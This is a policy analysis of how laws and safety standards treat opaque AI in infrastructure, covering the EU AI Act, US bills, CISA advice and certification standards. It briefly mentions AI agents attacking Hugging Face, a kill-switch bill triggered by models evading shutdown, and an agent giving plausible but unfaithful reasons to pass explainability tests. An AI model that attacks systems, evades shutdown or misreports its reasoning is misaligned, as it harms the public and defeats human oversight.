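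The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft, and some are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it monitors critical functions such as grid stability and supports decisions about them. It is not high-risk if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision, but the same software could fit both descriptions.

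Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect deviations from earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that a system producing a specific recommendation does not count as preparatory. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than any of these tasks.

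### The six systems under the Act

The table gives each example system's likely position, assuming the utilities are critical entities and the Commission adopts its draft unchanged.

| System | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Outside the Act | People wrote all its rules, so it is not an "AI system" |
| Load forecaster | Not high-risk | The draft excludes forecasts of energy demand |
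| Pump controller | Disputed | It optimises energy use, but its failure could endanger people |
| Train camera | High-risk on main-line trains if it is a safety component | Rail law, rather than the AI Act itself, must supply the detailed duties |
| Switching assistant | Unclear | It assists a user, but a crew's safety depends on its drafts |
| Maintenance agent | Probably not high-risk | The draft excludes much maintenance software |

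The relay has the clearest safety function of the six, but the Act does not cover it. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules people have written. This avoids the problem that the California Chamber of Commerce saw in SB 1011, whose definition probably covered decades-old controls.

The load forecaster is the easiest AI system to classify. The draft excludes even a forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes, because an error in that forecast could affect the grid's stability only indirectly.

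In the draft's traffic examples, software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but software that analyses traffic without directly triggering any change is not. A court might treat the pump controller like the traffic-light software, since it changes set-points directly. But the draft justifies the traffic-light example by road safety, and the pump controller's vendor can say that the controller only saves electricity. Because the classification depends on purpose, vendors have a reason to describe their products as energy savers.

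The infrastructure entry covers road traffic but no other form of transport, so it does not include railways. The train camera could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. However, main-line rail falls under Section B of Annex I, and most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that section. The EU plans to add equivalent requirements to the rail rules. EU law on railway interoperability excludes metros, where most driverless trains run, so a metro's braking camera might not be high-risk by either route. National railway safety rules would still apply to it.

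Whether the switching assistant is high-risk depends on what a regulator compares it to. Recital 7 excludes systems intended solely for user assistance. But the draft treats a real-time translation tool for transport staff as high-risk, because clear communication between drivers and the control centre contributes to safety. A regulator could compare the assistant to that tool, since switching orders are also safety-critical communications.

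The draft excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because separate safety systems remain in operation. But according to McCann FitzGerald, the draft counts detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting them could directly compromise physical integrity. The maintenance agent schedules inspections and does not detect cracks, so the entry probably does not cover it, even though cancelling an inspection could leave a cracked valve in service.

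An agent's vendor also has some control over whether it counts as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that under the draft, suppliers of general platforms for agents must consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or their systems will count as high-risk. If a utility then uses the agent for an excluded high-risk purpose, Article 25 of the Act makes the utility responsible as its provider. The July amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes describing which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, but the code does not limit what an agent may do.

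### What a high-risk system must provide

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is whoever uses the system, here the utility. The words "sufficiently" and "appropriately" make the required transparency depend on the task, and deployers need to be able to interpret the output, not the model. An engineer can interpret an output of 4.8 bar without knowing how the model produced it.

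The article also requires instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose and accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how to collect its logs. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A vendor could argue that this requirement does not apply to a system with no such ability. Article 13 does not require an interpretable model or a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

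Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The wording of paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This requires knowing where the system fails, which is less than knowing how it works.
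- (b) "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output too much. Awareness is easy to teach, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent automation bias.
- (c) "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the available tools for doing so.
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

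Points (d) and (e) let a person stop the system, but nothing in the paragraph requires her to approve each action. A person on the loop can be enough. Article 14 is therefore weaker than the restriction discussed in London and the ordinary rule in California's SB 833, but it does not make a driverless train wait for permission to brake. For the pump controller, a safe halt could mean that the local equipment holds the last acceptable set-point or returns to a conventional schedule. Cutting the controller's power might let a tank drain.

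A separate article requires the utility to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address several conditions for effective oversight, but the text sets no maximum workload or minimum detection rate. A properly trained and authorised operator who has to review 400 proposals in a shift might still miss many errors.

Other articles require risk management, automatic logs, and suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Providers must also report serious incidents, and must do so within two days of learning of one that causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. That deadline is much shorter than OpenAI's 83-day delay after the Medicare intrusion, but the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems. Companies that breach the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

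In most cases, no independent body checks an infrastructure system before a utility installs it. According to Recital 43 of the amendment, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently need their own assessment codes. The vendor of a high-risk pump controller would assess its own compliance, and regulators could examine the vendor's documents later.

### No right to an explanation

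Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article covers the systems listed in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2 thereof", which is the infrastructure entry (European Commission, *Article 86*, text as amended to 27 July 2026).

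The exclusion may make little difference when a water main bursts, because a resident whose cellar floods wants compensation, and a pump's set-point is hardly a decision about her. It matters more when a grid operator uses AI to choose which districts lose power first. If the AI counts as a safety component because it prevents a wider collapse, residents of those districts have no right under Article 86 to learn what part it played or why the operator chose them. The Act also exempts infrastructure systems from its fundamental rights impact assessment, so the operator need not study the effects on vulnerable residents under that rule. These systems are also listed in national registers instead of the EU database.

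AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not already give the person a right to an explanation. The GDPR could help a customer whose electricity a computer cuts off because of her payment history, but it is less likely to help a whole district that loses power because of its position on the grid.

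Security is a reason for some secrecy, since an explanation of which lines are most critical could help an attacker. But a utility could publish its priorities for restoring power without publishing its network diagram. The exclusion also affects only the public, since the utility still receives the information required by Article 13 and market regulators can demand documents from the vendor.

### Later dates and missing standards

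The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those used in infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for regulated products and their safety components from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment's stated reasons are late technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

The missing documents are harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general duties into detailed technical requirements. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Commission originally wanted the European standards bodies to finish them by April 2025. The July amendment still treats the delay as unresolved and requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time for the new dates. Until then, a vendor must decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means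 for a pump controller, and a regulator may later disagree.

Many systems will be exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. The amendment's recital 39 extends this to later copies of the same model. A vendor that sells the first unit of a high-risk pressure monitor in November 2027 could therefore install identical units at other private utilities in 2032 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which matters for city-run water supplies.

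This exemption could discourage vendors from improving old products, because a vendor that redesigns one loses the exemption. A vendor might also retrain the monitor's network every year without changing its structure, and the amendment does not specify whether new weights alone count as a significant change in design. Retraining can alter the monitor's behaviour more than a visible change to its code would.

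The amendment also exempts machinery from direct regulation under most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching safety requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. Some AI in industrial equipment will therefore face similar duties under a different law.

### The United States

Congress has not passed a general law on AI in critical infrastructure, and the states have gone in different directions. California has considered two bills, SB 1011 and SB 833, that would require human approval. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, instead limits government restrictions on the private use of computing to those that are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

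The Montana law also has a provision on critical infrastructure, which legislators weakened before passing it:

| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No such duty |
| Risk policy | The deployer must adopt a policy with a fallback, review it every year and test it | The deployer must develop a reasonable policy after deploying the AI, taking account of a recognised framework |

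Montana's bill as introduced would have let an inspector ask the water plant to switch off its pump controller and show that staff could take over. Under the enacted law, she can ask for a written policy, which the plant may write after switching the controller on. The policy could include a tested fallback, but the law does not require one. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has since published a Right to Compute Act, and legislators in New Hampshire and elsewhere have proposed similar protections. The two Montana texts differ so much that a description of the original bill is a poor guide to what any of these measures would require.

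One framework that satisfies Montana's rule is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. The framework helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, and it lists being explainable and interpretable among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It is voluntary and sets no minimum level for any of these characteristics. In 2026 NIST began work on a version for critical infrastructure and on standards for AI agents, including how an agent should identify itself and what access it should have. Such standards could make a state law like Montana's more demanding without being amended, since the law refers to the framework's latest version.

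US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI model. Possible triggers include a model evading a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

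The bill would generally apply to models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to shut a model down, report certain incidents and preserve the evidence. Regulators could respond in stages, from limiting a model's capabilities to shutting it down completely (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

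Of the six example systems, only the switching assistant and the maintenance agent are likely to use a model that large. The pump controller could flood a street despite being far below both thresholds. The bill would regulate the developer, not the utility, so it would not stop anyone from connecting a model to a plant.

A shutdown order could disrupt utilities that depend on the model. If a hundred utilities used it to schedule maintenance, all their agents would stop at once, and each utility would need another way to produce its schedule. A US order could also disable a model that European utilities use. Politico reports that other governments have become wary of American control over such models, and that the State Department has asked its diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch".

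Federal law could also override some state rules through pre-emption, the principle that a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a national law to replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so Montana's law continues to apply unless Congress or a court sets it aside. Members of Congress were still divided in July 2026 over how strictly to regulate AI, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

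The order proposed that a national law should still let states regulate their own purchase and use of AI. That exception would have protected a law like SB 833, which covered only state agencies, but it would not obviously protect SB 1011, which concerns private gas and electricity companies. Pre-emption could therefore stop states from controlling AI in a private power grid, while still letting them control it in their own pumping stations.

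### Other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's law but describes infrastructure more broadly. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes systems used in energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport if they could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The category is not limited to safety components, so it would be harder to argue that the pump controller is excluded than under the EU's law.

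Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, keep records and arrange human supervision. They must also be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them "to the extent technically feasible". Under that qualification, operators may legally keep using a neural network even if no current method can faithfully explain its output. They only have to provide whatever explanation the available methods allow.

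Britain has no general AI statute. Companies that supply essential services must take proportionate measures to secure their networks, whether or not they use AI. In May 2025 Ofgem, the energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI, which explains good practice under existing rules and does not ban opaque models. China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure likewise focus on security. Operators must prioritise secure and trustworthy products, and purchases that could affect national security need a government review. The review concerns who might interfere with the product, so a foreign model could fail even if it were transparent, and an opaque Chinese model could pass.

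### The nine agencies' advice

CISA's December 2025 guidance comes closer than any of these laws to distinguishing AI that may advise from AI that may act. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. It also concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can invent plausible but false information.

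A utility could still use the switching assistant under this advice if the operator makes the decision and has time to check every step. If she issues its drafts without reading them, the language model is in effect making a safety decision. The maintenance agent is a harder case because it works on the office network. It can cancel a routine printer inspection harmlessly, but if it cancels the inspection of a cracked valve, it is making a safety decision about physical equipment, no matter which network it runs on.

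The guidance is less strict about AI in general. It advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for the equipment. The pump controller acts every few minutes without approval, so the agencies would want a strong reason for using it. But limiting such control is not prohibiting it, so the guidance could still permit a controller whose set-points the local equipment can reject. It does not prohibit opaque models either, although it leaves open whether explanation tools are adequate for OT.

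The agencies also tell utilities to consider first whether established technology would do the job instead of AI, then compare the options on safety, security, performance, complexity and cost. For the pump controller, that would mean comparing its energy savings with those of a conventional pumping schedule. The EU has no equivalent test, so a provider that meets the AI Act's requirements can sell a complex system even if a simple one works equally well.

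Another recommendation is to send data out of the OT network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. This would suit the load forecaster, which needs readings from the grid but does not send it commands. A pump controller on an outside server has to send set-points back, so engineers could instead place it inside the plant and restrict the single connection it needs.

The advice on purchasing addresses opacity caused by secrecy. It recommends that utilities require vendors to disclose where their products contain AI, where the models run and which outside connections they make. It also recommends that utilities obtain the right to switch AI features off and a promise that the vendor will report signs that its AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These terms would bar a vendor from adding a neural network to a protective relay in a software update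 without telling the engineers, though they would not explain how the network works.

All of this is voluntary, like the 2026 guidance on agents, and the document states that it imposes no requirements. Still, a regulator could copy the recommendations into a licence, an insurer could make them a condition of cover, and a court might consider them when deciding whether a utility took reasonable care. A utility with enough bargaining power can also write the purchasing terms into its contract with a supplier, which makes them binding. A national grid operator probably has that power, but a small waterworks may have to accept the vendor's terms.

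## How far safety certification already excludes opaque systems

Engineering standards already keep most neural networks out of the equipment that prevents accidents, although they do not define opacity. The standards apply only to safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong.

### From hazard to evidence

The general international standard for safety functions is IEC 61508, and several industries have their own versions. Suppose the water plant's engineers want a pressure trip, a device separate from the pump controller that stops the pumps if the pressure stays above 5.5 bar for two seconds. They begin with a hazard analysis, which sets out what could go wrong, how often and how badly. They estimate that without the trip, the pressure would become dangerous about once in 10 years. The utility decides to tolerate a burst from this cause once in 5,000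 years, so the trip may fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it.

This figure determines the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously or more than once a year, such as a driverless train's braking, the standard bases the level on dangerous failures per hour instead.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous or frequent use | Equivalent to one failure in | Chance of failing when needed, rare use |
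|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The pressure trip needs SIL 2. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for its valves and sensors from records of similar parts. Software does not wear out, so it fails only because of human mistakes. By the 3/n rule, testing a single installation to show that it meets even the loosest SIL 1 rate would take 34 years. The standards therefore regulate how people develop software. Their tables grade each development technique at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

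Much of the evidence consists of traceability, an unbroken record that connects each requirement to the design, the code and the tests. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European standard EN 50716 for railway software, highly recommends traceability at SIL 1 and 2 and makes it mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. Under the standard, the requirements manager connects the software requirements to the system requirements, the designer connects the design to the software requirements, the programmer connects the code to the design, and the tester connects each test to a requirement. For the pressure trip, an assessor could follow "5.5 bar for two seconds" from the hazard analysis to a line of code, and then to a test that holds the pressure at 5.6 bar for three seconds.

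### Where a neural network stops fitting

For the train camera, engineers can complete the first steps without difficulty, listing the hazards, setting a target for missed obstacles and writing a requirement such as "detect a person on the track at 200 metres". They get stuck when they have to break that requirement down into detailed software requirements and connect each one to a part of the design. Training adjusts all the network's weights together, so engineers cannot point to the weights that implement "person" as they could point to the line of code that contains 5.5 bar.

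EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion note from the French rail safety authority, explains how learned models differ from conventional programs. A conventional program gives the expected result if its rules are complete and correctly coded. A learned model can calculate correctly and still give the wrong result, because the result depends on values acquired in training. The developer therefore also has to show that the training was sound.

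Some of the usual test evidence also means little for a neural network. For SIL 1 to 4, the railway standard requires a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. This measure is useful for a program with hundreds of branches, some of which run only in emergencies. But a neural network's code mostly repeats the same few operations on different numbers, so testers could reach almost complete coverage with a single video frame, without ever showing the network a person on the track.

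*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, acknowledges a gap between AI and conventional good practice and advises developers to fill it with alternative safety arguments. It notes that safety arguments traditionally depend on proving that a system behaves deterministically. This should not be a major obstacle for the train camera, since a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same frame. It is harder to show that the output is right for frames that nobody has tested.

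An interpretable model can avoid the problem. If a small decision tree learned from plant records contains five sensible rules, engineers can write those rules as requirements, program them conventionally and trace each one to a test. The assessor can then certify the rules without considering that they came from a machine-learned model. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer the kind of model Rudin recommends, even where an opaque one is slightly more accurate.

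### AI in the general standards

According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry dates from 2010 and concerns AI that corrects faults while a system runs, so it was hardly written with modern neural networks in mind. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a prohibition, because developers may still use the technique if they document their reasons and the assessor agrees. Another part of the standard suggests that AI could support supervision in "diverse channels", which are parallel systems built differently so that they are unlikely to fail together.

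Newer documents give developers more guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The train camera on a driverless line is an example of the first, and the pump controller with its separate pressure trip is an example of the second.

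TR 5469 also sorts AI by how well existing methods can deal with it. Developers can certify some simple learned models under present standards. Others need additional evidence to fill gaps in the standards, and for some, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. Opacity makes a model harder to classify as certifiable but does not automatically exclude it.

The technical report only provides information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a specification that developers could claim to follow. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as unchanged, so the specification keeps the same three arrangements. It is unfinished, and the part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* in the Serbian standards catalogue.

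### Whether the standards are binding

IEC 61508 is not a law. According to the IET, enforcing authorities in Britain require companies to show that a system is safe where necessary, and companies normally do this by following recognised standards. Without a suitable standard, they can argue from first principles, though the IET recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large. A utility could therefore legally install a neural network that the tables advise against, but it would have to make its own safety case and persuade the regulator.

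A licence, an insurance policy or a purchasing contract can make a standard binding, as it can with CISA's advice. But a small waterworks with no specialist regulator and a cheap contract may never have to show anyone a safety integrity level (SIL) calculation.

### Railways

The strictest written position on AI is in the railway software standard EN 50716, which classes "artificial intelligence and machine learning" as not recommended at every SIL from 1 to 4. IEC 61508, by comparison, is neutral at SIL 1. EN 50716 makes no recommendation for software below SIL 1. The same table advises just as strongly against dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running, so AI is one of several techniques that engineers avoid in safety software. The entry applies to learned models whether or not people can understand them, so it covers a readable learned decision tree as well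 as a deep network.

A draft amendment would keep these recommendations. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) explains that mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems do not yet exist. The amendment would give examples of AI uses that are not safety-critical and clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. CENELEC opened the draft to formal comment in April 2026 and expects to publish it in April 2027.

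European law sets the numerical targets. EPSF reports that if the failure of a technical function could directly cause a catastrophic accident, its developers need not reduce the risk further once the function fails no more than once in a billion hours. For a less severe "critical" accident, the limit is once in 10 million hours. Developers may use a looser target if they can show that it maintains the country's existing level of safety. That exception could matter a great deal for the train camera, because human drivers probably miss obstacles far more often than once in a billion hours.

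In 2023 French rail rules contained no requirements specific to machine learning. EPSF, the French rail safety authority, would require the part of a system that contains a learned model to be certifiable, reproducible and auditable. The safety target applies to the whole system, so radar or another sensor could compensate for some of the camera's errors. In EPSF's note, explainability matters mainly for investigating incidents, because investigators have to be able to analyse what the equipment did. French rail operators report more than 20,000 safety events a year. EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning and offers the note as a basis for debate.

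EPSF treats a model that advises a person separately from one that acts, but it does not assume that advice is safe. Its example is software that looks for cracks in rails and suggests maintenance. A worker can check a false alarm by inspecting the rail, but if the software misses a crack, she has no warning to question.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI works in a team with a person and can "automatically take decisions under human oversight". Level 3 covers more advanced automation. If the train camera were aviation equipment, it would be Level 1 when it sounded an alarm for a driver, Level 2 when it braked under a driver's supervision, and Level 3 when it operated unsupervised.

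EASA's guidance replaces the trace from each requirement to a line of code with "learning assurance". Developers have to document that their data represent the intended operating conditions and that the trained model performs well enough on data it has not seen. They also have to provide one kind of explanation for the people who use the system in operation and another for developers and investigators. Aviation is therefore the sector that most clearly includes explainability in its evidence, but the explanations have to suit each audience and the model itself does not have to be interpretable.

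These requirements are not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027. Until the rules are complete, developers must agree with EASA on how to show that an AI system meets existing safety requirements. A 2026 EASA paper states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so developers must supply additional evidence and controls.

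The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap on AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes to start with lower-risk uses. The distinction matters because evidence about a model may no longer apply once the model changes in flight. The roadmap sets no certification requirements of its own.

### Nuclear power

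The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Without that number, engineers cannot show that the component meets a safety integrity level (SIL). The regulators also doubt that testing alone could provide any significant assurance about most AI systems, because these have far too many internal states.

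They conclude that safety may have to come from the design around the AI. A conventional system can restrict the AI's inputs and outputs, or an independent one can deal with the consequences if the AI fails. They also remind developers that engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology, which may not be AI. Where no conventional system could prevent serious harm, they expect AI to be very hard to justify.

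The regulators sort uses of AI by the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy. The report's example systems would fit roughly as follows:

| | A person can check the output first | Little or no chance to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Switching assistant | Pump controller; train camera on a driverless line |
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Load forecaster, on most days | Maintenance agent ordering printer parts |

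The maintenance agent would move up a row if it could cancel valve inspections. The protective relay does not belong in the table because the regulators distinguish autonomy from automation that follows predefined rules, such as automatic reactor shutdown.

The paper treats explainability as a practical concern for operators. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and quickly recognise a malfunction, but they have little to compare a black box's behaviour with. The regulators suggest dividing AI into smaller modules with defined functions, partly so that people can trace faults. They do not make explainability a condition of approval, and the paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

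Later American work has not produced special rules for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports on its website that in October 2024 it completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI, though clarification could help in some areas. The NRC's website now calls the technology "super intelligence", even when describing software that classifies event reports. A rule based on that label would cover very different systems from a rule based on a system's role in shutting down a reactor.

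### The North American grid

Standards for grid operators in North America are legally mandatory. Robb (2026), the head of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), told Congress that NERC develops and enforces them under the Federal Power Act, overseen by a federal energy commission. The standards apply to the high-voltage grid and cover tasks such as protecting lines, training operators and securing computers. They contain no general ban on AI and no general requirement that it be explainable.

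Grid standards can exclude an opaque device indirectly. One standard limits how sensitive the relays on major transmission lines may be, so that they do not disconnect healthy but heavily loaded lines. Under its simplest criterion, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating. If that rating is 500 amperes, the limit is 750, and a relay set to trip at 800 complies. An inspector can confirm this from the settings sheet. If a utility replaced the relay with a neural network, it would have to show that no combination of readings could make the network trip at or below 750 amperes.

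AI that advises operators faces no such obstacle. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives operators real-time information and recommendations. NERC requires certified operators in the control room but does not require them to understand how a forecasting model works.

### What certification leaves out

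Certification requires a specification of what a function must do and evidence that it will do it. Regulators can therefore reject an opaque system without agreeing on a definition of opacity, and they can approve one if better evidence becomes available. But this method depends on someone identifying a safety function. The load forecaster, the switching assistant and the maintenance agent usually perform none. The pump controller also falls outside certification if engineers assign overpressure protection to the separate trip. The boundary resembles the "safety component" test in the EU AI Act, and gives vendors a similar reason to describe their products as efficiency aids.

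Systems outside the boundary can still undermine the functions inside it. The engineers gave the pressure trip a failure limit of one in 500 on the assumption that the pressure would become dangerous once in 10 years. If a learned controller drives the pressure that high once a year, the main could burst about once in 500 years instead of once in 5,000, even if the trip is unchanged. IEC 61508 partly guards against optimistic assumptions. Engineers may not assume that an uncertified control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and they still need evidence that a new controller fails dangerously no more often than that.

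The nuclear regulators describe a similar problem with software that only makes recommendations. If it recommends less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine might shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown could place an extra demand on the reactor's safety systems.

An office agent can weaken the trip itself. A stuck valve may stay hidden until somebody tests it, so the trip's average chance of being out of order is roughly

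(failure rate × time between tests) / 2

If a safety trip has 0.004 hidden failures a year and is tested annually, the average chance that it will fail when needed is one in 500. If the maintenance agent that schedules the tests cancels one, the average over the two years rises to one in 250. The assessor who certified the trip would have examined its valve, sensors and software, but probably not the agent.

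A ban on opaque AI in safety functions would therefore add little where certification is already strict, but more at utilities that no specialist regulator supervises. To cover the remaining risks, a law would have to require evidence about any system that can affect how often a plant needs its safety functions or whether anyone tests them, including simple scheduling software without AI.

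## Whether a ban could be drafted and enforced

Safety certification covers only the functions that engineers have identified as safety functions, so supporters of a ban want a broader rule. Inspectors would have to be able to determine from its wording which systems are illegal, and then find them.

### Three ways to write the ban

A legislature could define the forbidden systems by how they work, by whether people can understand them, or by what they do:

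- *Technique clause:* No operator of critical infrastructure may use a deep neural network to run it.
- *Property clause:* No operator of critical infrastructure may run it with an AI system whose output cannot be explained to the person operating the system.
- *Function clause:* No AI system may change critical infrastructure equipment or its settings unless a person has approved the change.

The table assumes that supporters mainly want to stop the pump controller, the driverless train's camera and the maintenance agent, because each can do serious harm before anyone reviews its action. A clause "misses" any of these three systems that it permits, and "catches needlessly" any other system that it prohibits.

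| System | Technique clause | Property clause | Function clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Allows | Allows | Allows, unless "AI" includes fixed rules |
| Load forecaster | Catches needlessly | Probably catches needlessly | Allows |
| Pump controller | Catches, but the vendor can evade it | Catches, unless a displayed reason is enough | Catches |
| Train camera, with a driver | Catches needlessly | Probably catches needlessly | Allows |
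| Train camera, driverless | Catches | Probably catches | Catches |
| Switching assistant | Catches needlessly | Catches needlessly, unless its written reasons count | Allows |
| Maintenance agent | Misses, unless office work counts as running infrastructure | Catches, unless its written reasons count | Misses, because it changes records and schedules |

The technique clause is the easiest to apply, but a vendor can get round it without changing how the plant behaves. Suppose a version of the pump controller uses four readings, each rounded to one of ten levels, which gives 10,000 possible combinations. The vendor can run the network once on each combination, store the resulting set-points in a table, and install only the table. The plant then contains no neural network, but its pumps run exactly as they would with one. With 40 readings the table would need 10⁴⁰ entries, too many to store,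 but the vendor could switch to several thousand combined decision trees, which are no easier to follow than the network. Extending the clause to anything derived from a neural network would close the loophole but would also prohibit short, readable rules that engineers had extracted from a network and checked.

The technique clause would also remove many tools that only advise. Utilities already use deep learning to forecast load and weather, manage vegetation near power lines and adjust customers' demand, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication.

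The effect of the property clause depends on which test of explainability the law adopts. A test that does not require explanations to be faithful would favour the wrong systems. The maintenance agent could pass it because it can write a fluent reason for anything it does, while the load forecaster could fail because it produces only a number.

The function clause comes closest to the harm that supporters fear, but its scope depends on the meaning of "AI" and "equipment". CISA uses a US statute's definition of AI, which covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" from machine- and human-based inputs. A bill that borrowed this definition might cover the relay. To cover the maintenance agent, drafters could add any record, schedule or message that affects how people maintain equipment. But that would also cover an email filter, since it can hide a contractor's warning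 about a cracked valve.

"Approved the change" is also hard to define. At the start of her shift, an operator might approve any set-point between 3 and 5 bar until midnight. If that counts as approval, the pump controller can run as before. If it does not, the law may also forbid her to approve a detailed six-hour pumping plan.

### Advice that nobody refuses

Some tools labelled decision support control the plant in practice, because staff follow every recommendation. A legislature might want to treat such a tool as closed-loop control, but a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that staff have stopped checking. Suppose 995 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are right. A dispatcher who catches every error accepts 99.5% of them, and one who checks nothing accepts 100%. A rule that reclassified any tool with an acceptance rate above 99% would penalise accurate tools even when staff checked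 every recommendation.

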